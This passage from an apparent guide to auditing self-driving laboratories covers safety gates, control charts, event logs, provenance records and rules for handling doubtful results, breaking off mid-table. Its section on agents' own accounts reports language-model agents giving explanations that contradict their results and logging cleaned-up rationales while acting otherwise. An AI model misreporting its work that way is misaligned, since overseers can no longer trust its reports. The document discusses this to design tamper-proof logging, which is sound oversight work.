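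### Before a step nobody can undo

Software can turn a heater down after a bad command, but it can't take a catalyst back out of a vial. For physical operations, *Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, in which either the whole change takes effect or none of it does. The transaction has six phases, and the first five give it the name CRUTD:

1. Create: the AI system requests a change, and the software logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
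2. Read: the software reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. Undergo: a digital twin, which is a simulation that sensor data keep up to date, works through the change.
4. Test: the software compares the simulated states, including those along the way, with the limits.
5. Do: the equipment carries out the change, and the software aborts it if the readings move too far from the prediction.
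6. Confirm: the software checks that the final state is the intended one and releases the equipment.

In the paper's example, an AI planner issues a command to inject a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, so the software rejects the command. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts this.

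The protection depends on how accurately the simulation estimates the heat released. For unfamiliar reactions, *Safe-SDL* suggests cautious assumptions until experiments provide better data. Autonomous laboratories are often used to find such reactions, so their simulations may be least accurate for the experiments that most need them.

A physical transaction that fails halfway also can't always return to its starting point. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes that each device's description mark irreversible operations, so that the software can require a higher level of approval for them and forbid automatic retries. Retries are a particular problem when a message gets lost. If the robot adds 1.0 mL of reagent but the confirmation never arrives, and the software sends the command again, the vial ends up with 2.0 mL. To prevent this, the proposal gives each command a unique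 key, and software discards any command whose key it has already processed. The proposal also distinguishes "accepted", which means that a command is in the device's queue, from "completed".

As in MADS-CPS, the dye laboratory's gates before heating and before emptying the vial stay shut if a check fails to run.

### After the measurement

Suppose the heating in run 212 goes well and the sample has an absorbance of 0.90, which is between the acceptance limits of 0.11 and 1.48. The software also checks the reading at the third wavelength for cloudiness and confirms that the three readings together are within the yield model's applicability domain.

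None of this shows that the robot put the right amount of sample into the instrument. Liu and colleagues checked this with an internal standard, acetanilide, which they added in equal amounts to every well after the reaction. If a transfer fails, the acetanilide signal falls along with the product signal. In the replayed campaigns, the agent had to treat an injection as invalid if the acetanilide signal was below a set value, try once more, and report the well as unmeasurable if the second try also failed. It was not allowed to turn an invalid measurement into a number, the mistake behind the false angles of 180° on the RAISE platform. Dividing the product signal by the acetanilide signal also corrects for differences in dilution between wells.

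A flawed measurement can still support a weaker claim. In the wells with the least dye, the agent found signs of an impurity that overlapped with the product, so it reported the amounts of product as upper limits.

Detecting some errors requires a second kind of measurement. *Safe-SDL* describes a synthesis in which a by-product had the same mass as the intended product. Mass spectrometry alone couldn't tell them apart, so the system continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add NMR spectroscopy, which is sensitive to how the atoms in a molecule are connected.

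If any check on run 212 returns "fail" or "unknown", the robot caps the vial and keeps it. A second measurement can show whether the instrument made an error, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it can't show whether the sample was prepared correctly. If the staff suspect that the pipette failed to add a reagent, they have to make the sample again.

Other problems appear only across several runs. In a separate campaign by Möller and colleagues, the operator told the agent it could stop if the instrument detected no signal, or if the yield was zero five or six times in a row when some product was expected. One zero may come from a bad recipe, but six in a row suggest a blocked line or an empty bottle. A rule like this works best when the optimiser is trying varied recipes, because six similar bad recipes would also give six zeros.

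### Drift that no sensor shows

The absorbance instrument's lamp may weaken or its optics may get dirty, and the software may not flag anything unusual in any single run. Staff can detect this drift by regularly measuring a reference sample, such as a dye solution with a known absorbance of 0.800. When the instrument is working well, repeated measurements of this solution have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.010.

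A control chart shows whether a new reference reading is within the usual scatter. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a reading is more than 3σ from the expected value, which here means below 0.770 or above 0.830. If nothing has changed and the errors follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance about once in 370 checks, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*.

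Suppose something shifts every reading upwards by 2σ, or 0.020. A true yield of 70% would then be measured as 71.75%. This error is more than half of the 3 points that the staff allow for errors in absorbance. The expected reference reading is now 0.820, which is 1σ below the alarm limit, so each check has a 16% chance of raising the alarm. Detection takes an average of 1/0.159, or about 6.3 checks. If the laboratory measures the reference after every 12 runs and the shift begins just after a check, an average of about 76 runs are affected before the alarm is raised. There is a 35% chance that the first six checks raise no alarm.

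Checking after every four runs would cut the average to about 25 exposed runs, but the instrument would have to make three times as many reference measurements. A better chart can also help. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations in the same direction:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k)

Here zᵢ is the deviation of reading i in units of σ, and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. The chart needs a second, matching sum to detect downward shifts. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting k to half the shift the chart should detect, and give 0.5 as a common default. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, four successive z values of 1.8, 2.2, 1.6 and 2.4 bring C to 1.3, 3.0, 4.1 and 6.0. The fourth reading triggers the alarm, although none of the readings was beyond 3σ.

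The table gives the average number of checks before an alarm. The false alarm figure for CUSUM comes from the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

| Shift | Shewhart chart, 3σ limits | CUSUM chart, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 4σ | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM chart detects small shifts much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. Software can run both charts on the same readings, though this causes a few more false alarms.

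### What a reference sample can miss

A reference sample tests only the steps it goes through. The dye solution goes straight into the absorbance instrument, so it can't reveal a drifting thermometer. The staff could instead repeat a reference recipe at 60 °C, from dispensing to measurement. If the liquid were 4 °C too warm, the yield would rise by about 2 points. If the yield normally has a standard deviation of 1 point, that is again a 2σ shift, which the Shewhart chart takes about six checks to find. A second, recently calibrated thermometer in the liquid would reveal a 4 °C error in one reading. The reference recipe is still useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for directly.

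Xu and colleagues warn that a short delivery and a drifting detector can also cancel each other out. If the pipette delivers 3% too little of the sample and the instrument reads 3% too high, the reference recipe still appears to give the right result. The reference solution would reveal the detector's error, and weighing a dispensed volume of liquid would reveal the pipette's.

The reference solution can itself change, for example if the dye fades in the light. The staff therefore keep a second bottle in the dark and use it only after an alarm, to help show whether the instrument or the solution has changed.

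A constant measurement error may do little harm to the search. Zhang simulated a loop whose instrument read 20% too high or too low, with the target expressed on the same wrong scale. The best method that kept learning from new measurements still needed only about 3.2 of them, while a model that started with perfect knowledge but never updated it needed between 5.8 and 7.3. But any yields the laboratory reports will still be 20% wrong. And if the error grows during a campaign, later recipes can look better than earlier ones even when their true yields are no higher.

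### False alarms

Every extra check can also stop a good run. If the dye laboratory applied 20 independent checks to each run, and each gave a false alarm once in 370 runs, about 5% of good runs, or about 11 in 212, would set off at least one false alarm.

Frequent readings cause a similar problem. In an hour of heating, the thermometer takes 360 readings. If each has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, in addition to the errors included in the guard band, the highest reading will typically be about 0.3 °C above the actual temperature. That would remove the margin of a run whose liquid read 61.2 °C without the noise. Averaging the readings over each minute reduces the effect to about 0.1 °C, but also blurs a spike that lasts only a few seconds. Before choosing whether to average, the staff need to know whether such a spike would affect the yield.

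A check that waits for confirmation gives fewer false alarms but responds later. *Safe-SDL* recommends measuring the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags and the delay between detecting a hazard and acting on it. For a dye at 60 °C, a delay of 20 seconds is probably harmless. *Safe-SDL* also mentions a heating technique that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Protection for that technique has to be automatic or built into the equipment, because no person could respond in time.

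The test plan in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* includes deliberate faults, partly because a record without accidents doesn't show that the checks work. There may have been no faults to catch. In the dye laboratory, staff could unplug the thermometer during a test run, register an expired bottle and load a cloudy sample, then see which checks respond and how long they take.

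## Recording a departure

In run 212, the temperature reading peaks at 61.8 °C with a set point of 60 °C. The software withholds the yield and alerts the staff, but the chemist who decides what to do with that result may not look until the next morning, and somebody may question it a year later. A note such as "temperature slightly high, run fine" wouldn't help either of them, because it leaves out how high the temperature went and for how long, and gives a judgement instead of the evidence.

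A full record might look like this:

| Question | Entry for run 212 |
|---|---|
| What had the staff declared? | Envelope version 2: from the end of the warm-up (14:15:00) until the heater switches off (15:15:00), the liquid stays within 2.0 °C of the set point. Acceptance limit for readings: 1.5 °C. |
| What happened? | Highest reading 61.8 °C, at 14:32:50. Margin −0.3 °C. Chance that the liquid was above 62.0 °C: about 25%. Result of the check: unknown. |
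| For how long? | 21 readings in a row above 61.5 °C, from 14:31:20 to 14:34:40. Duration: between 3 min 20 s and 3 min 40 s. |
| How did it come to light? | The temperature monitor raised an alert at 14:31:21. |
| What was the cause? | Not established. The heater's power rose sharply 20 seconds before the temperature did. |
| Where is the evidence? | Temperature log, heater log, clock offsets and calibration file, each with its hash. |
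| Which results does it affect? | The yield of run 212. The optimiser received no value. If the thermometer is at fault, also runs 205 to 211, which followed its last good check. |
| Who or what decided the next step? | 14:36: the duty chemist, by name, let the heating finish. 15:20: the release rule held the yield, and the robot capped the vial and kept it. |
| What is still open? | The decision on the yield. |

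The duration is a range because the thermometer takes a reading only every ten seconds. The liquid's temperature may have risen above the limit up to ten seconds before the first high reading and fallen back below it up to ten seconds after the last.

The record should leave the cause open until someone has evidence for it. If the chemist records a guess, such as "heater overshoot", as the cause, later readers may mistake it for a finding. When the staff find the cause, they should add it in a dated entry and leave the original entry unchanged.

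Staff may notice a departure long after it began. Suppose a check after run 216 shows that the thermometer reads 4 °C low. Nobody knows when the drift started, so the record should include the dates of the last good check and the first bad one.

### Events and clocks

The evidence behind the record comes from an event log, a list of what the programs and devices did and when. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes a log with six types of event: proposal, gate decision, dispatch, acknowledgement, completion and compensation, which is an action to make up for a failed step. The heating in run 212 would produce five entries:

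| Event | Type | System clock | Heater's clock | What happened | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal | 120.0 s | | The software asks for 60 °C for an hour after the warm-up | |
| 2 | Gate decision | 120.1 s | | Every check before heating passes | 1 |
| 3 | Dispatch | 120.2 s | | The command goes to the heater | 2 |
| 4 | Acknowledgement | 120.4 s | 14:01:00 | The heater accepts the command | 3 |
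| 5 | Completion | 4,620.4 s | 15:16:00 | The heater reports that it has switched off | 4 |

The system clock is monotonic, meaning it only counts upwards. If someone sets the computer's time of day back by a minute, a later event could appear to come before an earlier one, but the change doesn't affect the monotonic count.

The log also needs each device's own time and its offset from the system clock. In run 212, the heater's clock was 60 seconds fast, so its log recorded a burst of power at 14:30:40 that really came at 14:29:40. The thermometer's log has the temperature starting to rise at 14:30:00. Without the heater's offset, the burst would appear to have come too late to explain the rise.

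Messages from different devices can arrive out of order, so the order of arrival doesn't show which event led to which. The "parent" column links each event to the one that prompted it, such as an outcome to its command. These links can't establish that the burst of power heated the liquid; staff have to judge that from the physics.

In the proposed system, software may send a command only after its proposal and gate decision are saved in the log, so a broken log stops new commands. The current version is simpler and stores commands and device messages with the time of day they reached the database. The program only adds entries, but someone with administrator access could still alter old ones. A common protection is to store in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that an edited entry no longer matches its hash.

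### Three ways to end up without a yield

The event log can separate failures that would all appear in a results table as an empty cell:

- A bad proposal: the agent asks for the wrong bottle although its inputs were correct. The log has a complete chain of events, starting from a wrong request.
- A blocked action: the gate refuses to start the heater because the thermometer has stopped sending readings. The log has a gate decision but no dispatch.
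- A device failure: the heater accepts the command and then burns out. The log has an acknowledgement but no completion.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* labels these departures MODEL, SAFETY and DEVICE. If several things go wrong, the main label describes the first event that kept the run from finishing normally. A heater fault that later trips the gate is a device failure, with the gate's response as a secondary label. Without this rule, a laboratory might replace a working heater because its gate was too strict, or retrain a model because a heater had failed.

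These labels apply only to failed or aborted runs. Run 212 finished, so it would get none of them, and someone who looked only for failures would miss it.

An acknowledgement also doesn't prove that anything physical happened. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops its own robot skills and device controls. Some of its devices failed without returning an error, so the agent couldn't tell success from failure. As a test for this problem, Xu and colleagues propose that a reader should be able to follow one sample through every operation and see whether each command was acknowledged, physically verified or left unresolved. When the robot in the dye laboratory reports that it has dispensed reagent B, the entry should read "acknowledged". It should change to "verified" only after a physical check, such as the robot weighing the vial.

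### Readings that nobody took

For one experiment, Bai and colleagues kept a plate of samples at 60 °C for eight hours. The project's web page has a chart of the incubator's temperature, captioned "Gaps mark unlogged periods". Joining the line across those gaps would have implied that the temperature was logged throughout.

In the dye laboratory, an unlogged period during the heating is a departure even if the readings before and after it are perfect. Near the set point, the liquid can warm or cool by at most 1.0 °C a minute. If the thermometer reads 60.0 °C, logs nothing for ten minutes and then reads 60.0 °C again, the liquid could have warmed to 65 °C over five minutes and cooled again over the next five. In a two-minute gap, it could have reached only 61 °C. The record should therefore include the length of the gap and the readings at both ends, because they limit how far the temperature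 could have strayed.

Missing, stale and interpolated readings need different marks because each can mislead differently. If the software stores a missing reading as zero, a liquid that should be at 60 °C appears to be at 0 °C. If it repeats an old value as new, the record can miss a real peak. A value interpolated on a straight line between two readings can't be higher than both, so it can't reveal a peak either.

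The marks must stay with the values whenever the values are passed on. The auditable-laboratory framework gives the AI model that proposes actions explicit "missing" and "stale" flags, and it also marks interpolated values as interpolated. Someone reviewing a poor decision can then tell whether the model lacked a measurement or received it but didn't use it.

### Flags that travel with the data

Oceanographers use such marks. The *Manual for Real-Time Oceanographic Data Quality Control Flags* (2020), from IOOS, the US network of ocean observing systems, sets out the QARTOD scheme, which gives each value a number: 1 for pass, 2 for not evaluated, 3 for suspect or of high interest, 4 for fail and 9 for missing.

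The scheme marks doubtful data and generally keeps them. In the manual's example, a sudden thunderstorm produces wind speeds outside the expected range. Software that automatically deleted these readings would remove the evidence of the storm. Automatic deletion could also remove useful data from a dye campaign, where an unusually high yield may result from a fault or be the discovery the laboratory is looking for.

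The dye laboratory could adapt the scheme like this, with a second mark to give the reason:

| What the temperature log contains | Main flag | Second mark |
|---|---|---|
| 60.2 °C, measured | 1 | |
| 61.8 °C, measured | 3 | Outside the acceptance limit |
| 63.0 °C, measured | 4 | More than 2.5 °C from the set point |
| 60.2 °C, measured, but the check crashed | 2 | Software error |
| No value | 9 | No message from the thermometer |
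| 60.2 °C, repeated from a minute earlier | 9 | Stale, with the time of the original reading |
| 60.2 °C, calculated from its neighbours | 9 | Interpolated |

So far the laboratory's checks have returned "unknown" for anything flagged 2, 3 or 9, but these cases call for different responses. If a check crashed, the staff can rerun it on the same log. If a reading is suspect, they can estimate the likely effect on the yield. If a reading is missing, it can't be recovered, so they have to look for other evidence.

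IOOS calls the result of a single test a secondary flag and recommends a primary flag equal to the worst secondary flag. CORIOLIX, a shipboard data system based on QARTOD, attaches a string of 30 digits to each value, with each digit's position identifying the test. Users can filter data quickly by the primary flag and check the individual results to see which test failed when repairing a sensor.

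Taking the worst flag works for a single observation but would be too strict for a whole run. The dye laboratory allows one missing temperature reading in any six, so a run with a single flag 9 among 360 readings can still pass. The run's overall flag should come from the result of the check.

### Linking a result to its sources

Flags describe values one at a time. To find out which results a faulty thermometer or calibration file affects, the staff also need links between them. A provenance record supplies these, and the usual vocabulary for one is W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the body that develops standards for the web. It has three basic types:

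- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a vial, a file or a yield.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as heating a vial or converting a reading.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

Named relations connect them. For the yield of run 212, the main ones would be:

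| Relation | Meaning in run 212 |
|---|---|
| used | The conversion used the absorbance readings and the calibration file |
| wasGeneratedBy | The conversion produced the yield |
| wasDerivedFrom | The yield comes from the absorbance readings |
| wasAssociatedWith | The analysis program carried out the conversion |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The program worked for the duty chemist, who keeps some of the responsibility |

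One object can count as several entities. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can be two entities, joined by the activity of driving. Likewise, the vial before heating and the vial after heating are two entities. The 61.8 °C peak therefore applies to the heated vial and everything measured from it, and is no reason to doubt the reagents that went in.

Derivation is a stronger claim than use. A painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. The painter used that paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. A search for affected results should start with the broader "used" links, because it is easier to clear a result later than to find one the search missed.

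PROV only records what happened, so the laboratory still needs its own checks to judge whether it was good enough.

### Packing the record with the data

Links break when someone copies the results to another computer and leaves the logs behind. RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) prevents this by putting the files in one package with a machine-readable description. *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate* defines a crate as a structured archive of all the items that contributed to a research outcome. The current version of the format is 1.2, from June 2025. An extension called Workflow Run RO-Crate packages a run's provenance with its inputs, outputs and code, and several workflow systems already support it, according to *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026).

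The crate for run 212 would hold the envelope, the recipe, the raw light intensities, the temperature and event logs, the calibration files and the departure record. The RO-Crate guide *Detailing provenance of entities* describes each step as an action with an agent, an instrument, an object and a result. For the absorbance measurement, these would be the responsible chemist, the instrument with its serial number, the vial and the data file. A failed action can include a status and an error message.

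The guide also covers corrections. If someone edits a file, the crate should keep the old version and add an action with the old file as its object and the new one as its result. If a chemist removed a spike from the temperature log, the crate would therefore hold both versions, the chemist's name and the date of the edit.

PROV and RO-Crate are general formats, so neither has a built-in field for a margin such as −0.3 °C. The laboratory has to define such fields itself and use the same definitions in every run.

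### What ordinary archives lose

Saved files may not amount to a record of an experiment, although many laboratories assume they do. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tested how much they could reconstruct from about 118,000 measurements that an atomic force microscope had saved between 2023 and 2026. They could recover working sessions and common sequences of actions, but only about 20% of the records identified the material, and none showed whether a person, a script or an AI agent was in control. The archive also did not record probe replacements, so the researchers had to infer possible replacements from jumps in the calibration values.

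In sessions that people appear to have run by hand, repeating an image with changed settings took up 31.8% of measuring time. Each retry implies that someone judged the previous image inadequate, but the files don't record why. Most failed operations and unsaved adjustments left no file, so the instrument may have been in use during periods without files. Kalinin and colleagues recommend logging aborted measurements, warnings and failed calibrations as well as successes, and recording who or what controlled each action.

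A reported number may lose its link to the raw file even when the file survives. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited their own materials laboratory. In six manually recorded studies, they compared 26 stored values with what their software extracted from the attached files. Thirteen matched, four differed, and nine had no counterpart that the software could extract. Those nine may be correct, but nobody could check them this way.

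One of the mismatches was a hardness recorded as 14.1 gigapascals, for which the software now gave 8.97. The file or the software might have changed, or someone might have analysed a different dent in the sample. Nobody could tell which from the database alone, because the notebook hadn't stored the software version with the value and had no hash for 62% of files. Another entry gave the thickness of a coating as 319.4 metres.

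Penkov and Shen then redesigned the notebook to store each value with its source file, the version of the program that read it, and any selection or formula involved. Software can rerun the extraction and report values that no longer match. In two later studies recorded by AI agents, every stored value passed this test. This was a small trial by the system's developers, but the dye laboratory could copy the idea with little effort by storing the calibration file and program version beside each yield.

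### An agent's account of its own work

A language-model agent that runs an experiment can also write a fluent summary of it. The summary can help readers find the relevant part of a log, but it can't replace the log. Twist and colleagues cite a particle-physics study in which agents gave explanations that contradicted their own numerical results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may log a cleaned-up rationale while acting on a different one, and that steps taken outside the monitored system leave no trace.

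The devices and the control software should therefore write the log directly, somewhere the agent can't edit it. If the agent reports that run 212 "stayed at 60 °C throughout", anyone can check that claim against the 21 high readings in the log.

Agents can also keep careful records. In Penkov and Shen's laboratory, before the redesign, two agents named the source file for every number they reported, and the numbers that were spot-checked were correct. But the agents wrote all of this in free text and entered no results in the notebook's table of values, where software could have checked them.

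An agent's reasons still belong in the record, as a statement attributed to the agent. Kalinin and colleagues suggest recording the agent's goal, the evidence it had, the options it considered, its choice and any human override. They ask for much less detail from people, who can't describe every adjustment they make.

### Telling the people who use the result

Laboratories that test products for customers already have a duty to report departures. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, lists "additions to, deviations, or exclusions from the method" among the required contents of a report, as quoted in PJLabs' *Reporting Results* (2024). Laboratories must include the listed items "unless the laboratory has valid reasons for not doing so", according to European Accreditation's *Question on Requirements for test reports*.

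For run 212, the record could state: "The temperature reading was above the acceptance limit of 61.5 °C for up to 3 min 40 s and reached 61.8 °C. The liquid may have exceeded the method's limit of 62.0 °C." Readers can then judge whether the departure matters for their purpose, which they couldn't do if the record said only "minor temperature deviation".

The standard also has rules about the evidence behind such a statement, which IECEx's *Checklist for Testing and Calibration Laboratories* (2018) reproduces. A laboratory must record environmental conditions that affect the validity of results. If equipment gives questionable results, the laboratory must take it out of service until someone has verified it, and examine the effect of the fault. Equipment records must include software and firmware versions, calibration dates and any malfunction or repair. If a laboratory amends an issued report,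 the new version must identify what changed and refer to the original, as NIST's *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018) summarises.

A research laboratory doesn't have to follow the standard unless it claims to conform or a customer or regulator requires it, but the reporting rule is still worth adopting. In a closed loop, a yield also needs a flag that software can act on, because the yield usually goes first to the optimiser, which won't process a sentence at the end of a report.

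### The cost of logging

Numerical logs take far less storage than video. At 360 readings a run and a generous 100 bytes a reading, the temperature logs for all 212 runs take up less than 8 megabytes. A camera that records at 5 megabits a second produces about 2.3 gigabytes an hour, or nearly 480 gigabytes for the same runs.

It is safer to keep video from every run until the system next passes a reference check, and then delete the footage from runs without a problem. Keeping video only from runs with a detected departure would discard the evidence for any departure that the checks had missed.

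Another way to save space is to store less about each step. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes a way to monitor groups of language-model agents while storing only identifiers, hashes and redacted parameters. This also protects confidential content. But nobody can recover a temperature log from its hash, so the laboratory has to keep the original if it wants to investigate a departure.

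Logging can also slow the equipment down, particularly if each command has to wait for the log. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* includes a plan to measure this overhead by sending identical commands, but nobody has run the test yet.

### Too many alarms

Every departure needs a record, but few need someone's immediate attention. The dye laboratory's 20 checks would cause false alarms in about 11 of 212 good runs. If two real departures also occurred in that time, 11 of the 13 alarms would be false, and the staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms.

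The software should send one message when a breach begins and update the same record until it ends. Sending a message for every reading above the limit would produce 21 messages in run 212 alone. If the temperature hovers around 61.5 °C, the software can treat crossings less than a minute apart as one departure. It should also group alarms that share a cause, since an unplugged thermometer will produce missing readings, a failed check and a closed gate within seconds.

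Staff can sort alarms by how soon someone has to act. A failed extraction fan needs an immediate alarm. A single held yield can wait for a list the next morning if the sample is stable overnight, because the robot has kept the vial. Five held yields in a row need attention sooner, because the laboratory may be wasting reagents.

When someone mutes an alarm, the log should record who did so, why and until when. Muting should stop only the messages. The check still has to run, and the software still has to record the departure and hold back the yield.

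## Deciding what to do with the affected results

The yield of run 212 is still on hold because the temperature reading went 0.3 °C beyond the acceptance limit. Somebody has to choose a disposition, which is the decision to accept, correct, restrict, repeat or reject an affected result.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to have a procedure for what it calls nonconforming work, and IAEA's *L11 Non-conformance management*, a lecture from the International Atomic Energy Agency, reproduces the clause. An autonomous laboratory can cover the same ground in this order:

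1. Make the system safe. Put the equipment into its fallback state if anyone could get hurt, and save the logs before restarting a device.
2. Hold the result, so that it reaches neither the optimiser nor a report.
3. Find what else the problem affects. A faulty thermometer may have spoiled earlier runs and will spoil the next one too.
4. Find the cause.
5. Choose a disposition.
6. Tell everyone who used the result.

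The laboratory holds and traces the affected results before looking for the cause, because the search may take days and the loop would meanwhile keep building on doubtful data. The standard lets the laboratory decide how much work to stop based on the risk, but requires it to define who handles the affected work and who may authorise a restart.

The IAEA distinguishes a correction, which deals with the immediate problem, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. Remeasuring a bad sample is a correction, while checking the thermometer more often is a corrective action. The standard requires corrective action if the problem could recur.

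### Five dispositions

| Disposition | When it is justified | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Further evidence shows that the original claim holds | A check crashed, but passes when the staff rerun it on the same log |
| Correct | The staff know the size of the error and how uncertain that figure is | The thermometer read 1.0 °C low throughout |
| Restrict | The evidence supports a narrower or less precise claim | An overlapping impurity turns a yield into an upper limit |
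| Repeat | The staff can measure the sample or run the recipe again, under rules they set beforehand | The sample was too dark for the instrument |
| Reject | Somebody has shown an error that breaks the link between the reading and the claim, and no correction can restore it | The robot measured the wrong vial |

A rejected result stays in the record, along with the reason for rejecting it.

For run 212, the burst of heater power suggests that the liquid really did get warmer. The staff can't accept the yield as it stands because they can't show that the liquid stayed below 62.0 °C. Allowing for measurement error, though, it probably peaked no higher than 62.3 °C. At 0.5 percentage points per degree, a whole hour at 62.3 °C would change the yield by about 1.2 points, compared with the 1 point they allow for temperature. They can therefore restrict the result, releasing the yield as correct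 to within 5.2 points instead of 5.

The real error is probably much smaller, since the reading was high for less than four minutes. But the staff measured the 0.5 points per degree on a different recipe. If run 212 turns out to be among the best in the campaign, they should repeat it.

### A laboratory error has to be shown

Drug companies have detailed rules for rejecting results. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) explains what the agency expects when a test result falls outside its acceptance criteria. The guidance is not binding, but the regulations behind it require an investigation. A company has a motive to blame a laboratory error, because it can lose the whole batch if the failure is genuine.

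The investigation starts with the measurement. A supervisor examines the raw data, calculations, instruments and reagents, and where possible the solutions the analyst tested. Rerunning the same solution through the instrument can provide strong evidence that the instrument was at fault, so the dye laboratory's robot also has good reason to keep the vial. If this stage finds no error, the company investigates production as well.

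The company may invalidate a result only if someone observed and documented an event that could reasonably have caused it. Without such evidence, the original result still counts, even if later tests pass.

A statistical outlier test can show that a chemical measurement is unusual but not why, so it isn't enough to invalidate the measurement. Averaging can also mislead. Suppose a drug must contain 90 to 110% of its stated dose. A first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which would pass, but the retests tend to confirm that the dose is low. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but their spread suggests that the measurement is unreliable.

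Sometimes nobody finds a cause. In another of FDA's examples, a result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. Investigators find no laboratory error, the production records are normal, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The company might then release the batch, but it has to give the 89.5% result full consideration and keep it on file.

The guidance also tells analysts not to finish a test they expect to invalidate just to see the result. A research laboratory may have good reason to finish, because a run at the wrong temperature can still be informative. But someone who has seen an excellent yield will find it easier to excuse the departure. The dye laboratory can hide the yield from the person deciding what to do with the result until that person has written down a decision and a reason.

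### Repeating until a test passes

FDA inspectors have found companies that repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the failures, a practice known as "testing into compliance". Suppose a bad sample has a 10% chance of passing a test. In seven tries, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. FDA guidance therefore says that companies should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results.

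An optimiser that drops inconvenient runs does the same thing. Suppose its model predicts a yield of 75% for a recipe that really gives 73%, and results scatter with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the software treats anything below 74% as a failed run and repeats it, each attempt has a 16% chance of being kept. It takes about six attempts on average to get a result the software keeps, and the kept results average 74.5%. The model then looks almost right because the software has discarded the runs that could have corrected it.

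To prevent this, the reason for dropping a run has to come from evidence other than the yield, such as a gap in the temperature log. Staff should also investigate surprisingly high yields as carefully as low ones.

A campaign by Möller and colleagues shows how hard it can be to decide what to do with affected results. Their agent ran reactions in a flow reactor, and an NMR spectrometer measured the yields. The software rejected a measurement if the product's peak in the spectrum was too broad. One set of conditions failed this test twice, with estimated yields of about 27% and 26%. The operator asked for one more try, which passed at 45%, and only that value went to the optimiser. For another set of conditions, a failed run gave about 25% and its repeat gave 48.5%.

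Broad peaks are a much better reason for rejecting a run than a low yield, but all three rejected estimates were only a little over half of the values that replaced them. The broad peaks may have made the yields look lower than they were, or the reactions may have gone worse, in which case the campaign kept only the better outcomes. The agent listed possible causes, including poor mixing and problems with the spectrometer's magnetic field, but didn't establish which was responsible. Measuring the same liquid twice would have helped distinguish a bad measurement from a bad reaction.

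The extra attempt also came after the operator had seen two failures. The right time to change a retry limit is before any runs begin, and the operator did this for the next campaign by setting the limit at three.

The researchers rightly kept a suspicious result from the same campaign. The first reaction gave a yield of exactly zero, and the operator asked the agent to investigate. The raw data showed that the spectrometer had completed all 32 planned scans and clearly detected another fluorine compound. It detected no peak where the product should have been, so the zero was probably genuine.

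### A sample too dark to measure

Suppose run 230 has a set point of 78 °C and its sample gives an absorbance of 1.90, but the staff calibrated the instrument only up to 1.50. The IAEA lists measurements made outside an instrument's application range as an example of nonconforming work.

The software could extend the calibration line to 1.90, but stray light would make the reading too low, and cloudiness, which starts above 1.45 at this temperature, would make it too high. Nobody can work out the size of each error from a single reading.

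The robot therefore mixes equal volumes of the sample and hot solvent, and measures again. The diluted sample reads 0.98, within the acceptance limits of 0.11 and 1.48, and the reading at the third wavelength shows no sign of cloudiness. Multiplying by two gives 1.96, which the software uses to calculate the yield. If each volume has a standard uncertainty of 1%, the dilution adds an uncertainty of about 0.7%. As a further check, the robot can measure a fourfold dilution, which should read about 0.49.

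This repeat is justified because the 1.90 reading was outside the calibrated range, regardless of the yield it implied. The staff should add the dilution procedure to the envelope before the campaign, and they should keep both readings in the record.

noze's *Model Hardware Standard* describes a similar decision by an AI agent at Carnegie Mellon University. The agent was measuring a dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes with concentration. At a top concentration of 200 µg/mL, the readings saturated and the curve fitted them poorly. With no human involved, the agent discarded the plate and ran a new one with a top concentration of 100 µg/mL. Saturation, unlike a poor fit alone, was a good reason to repeat the measurement. But the new curve supports claims only up to 100 µg/mL.

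*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that the agent needed permission to judge the measurement, to use up another plate, and to change the concentration range. A laboratory can grant any of these permissions without the others.

### A thermometer that reads low

Suppose a check shows that the thermometer reads 1.0 °C low, and the laboratory has done 200 runs since the last good check. The staff find these runs by following the provenance links from the thermometer to every result that used it. Kramer (2021), in a training webinar on ISO/IEC 17025, calls this "reverse traceability".

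Kramer also gives the rule "as found = as used", meaning that staff should assume the thermometer had the same error throughout the period. On that assumption, the true temperature was 1.0 °C above each reading. It was within the acceptance limit of 1.5 °C either side of the set point only if the original reading was between 2.5 °C below the set point and 0.5 °C above it.

| Original readings, relative to the set point | Runs | Earlier decision | After adding 1.0 °C |
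|---|---|---|---|
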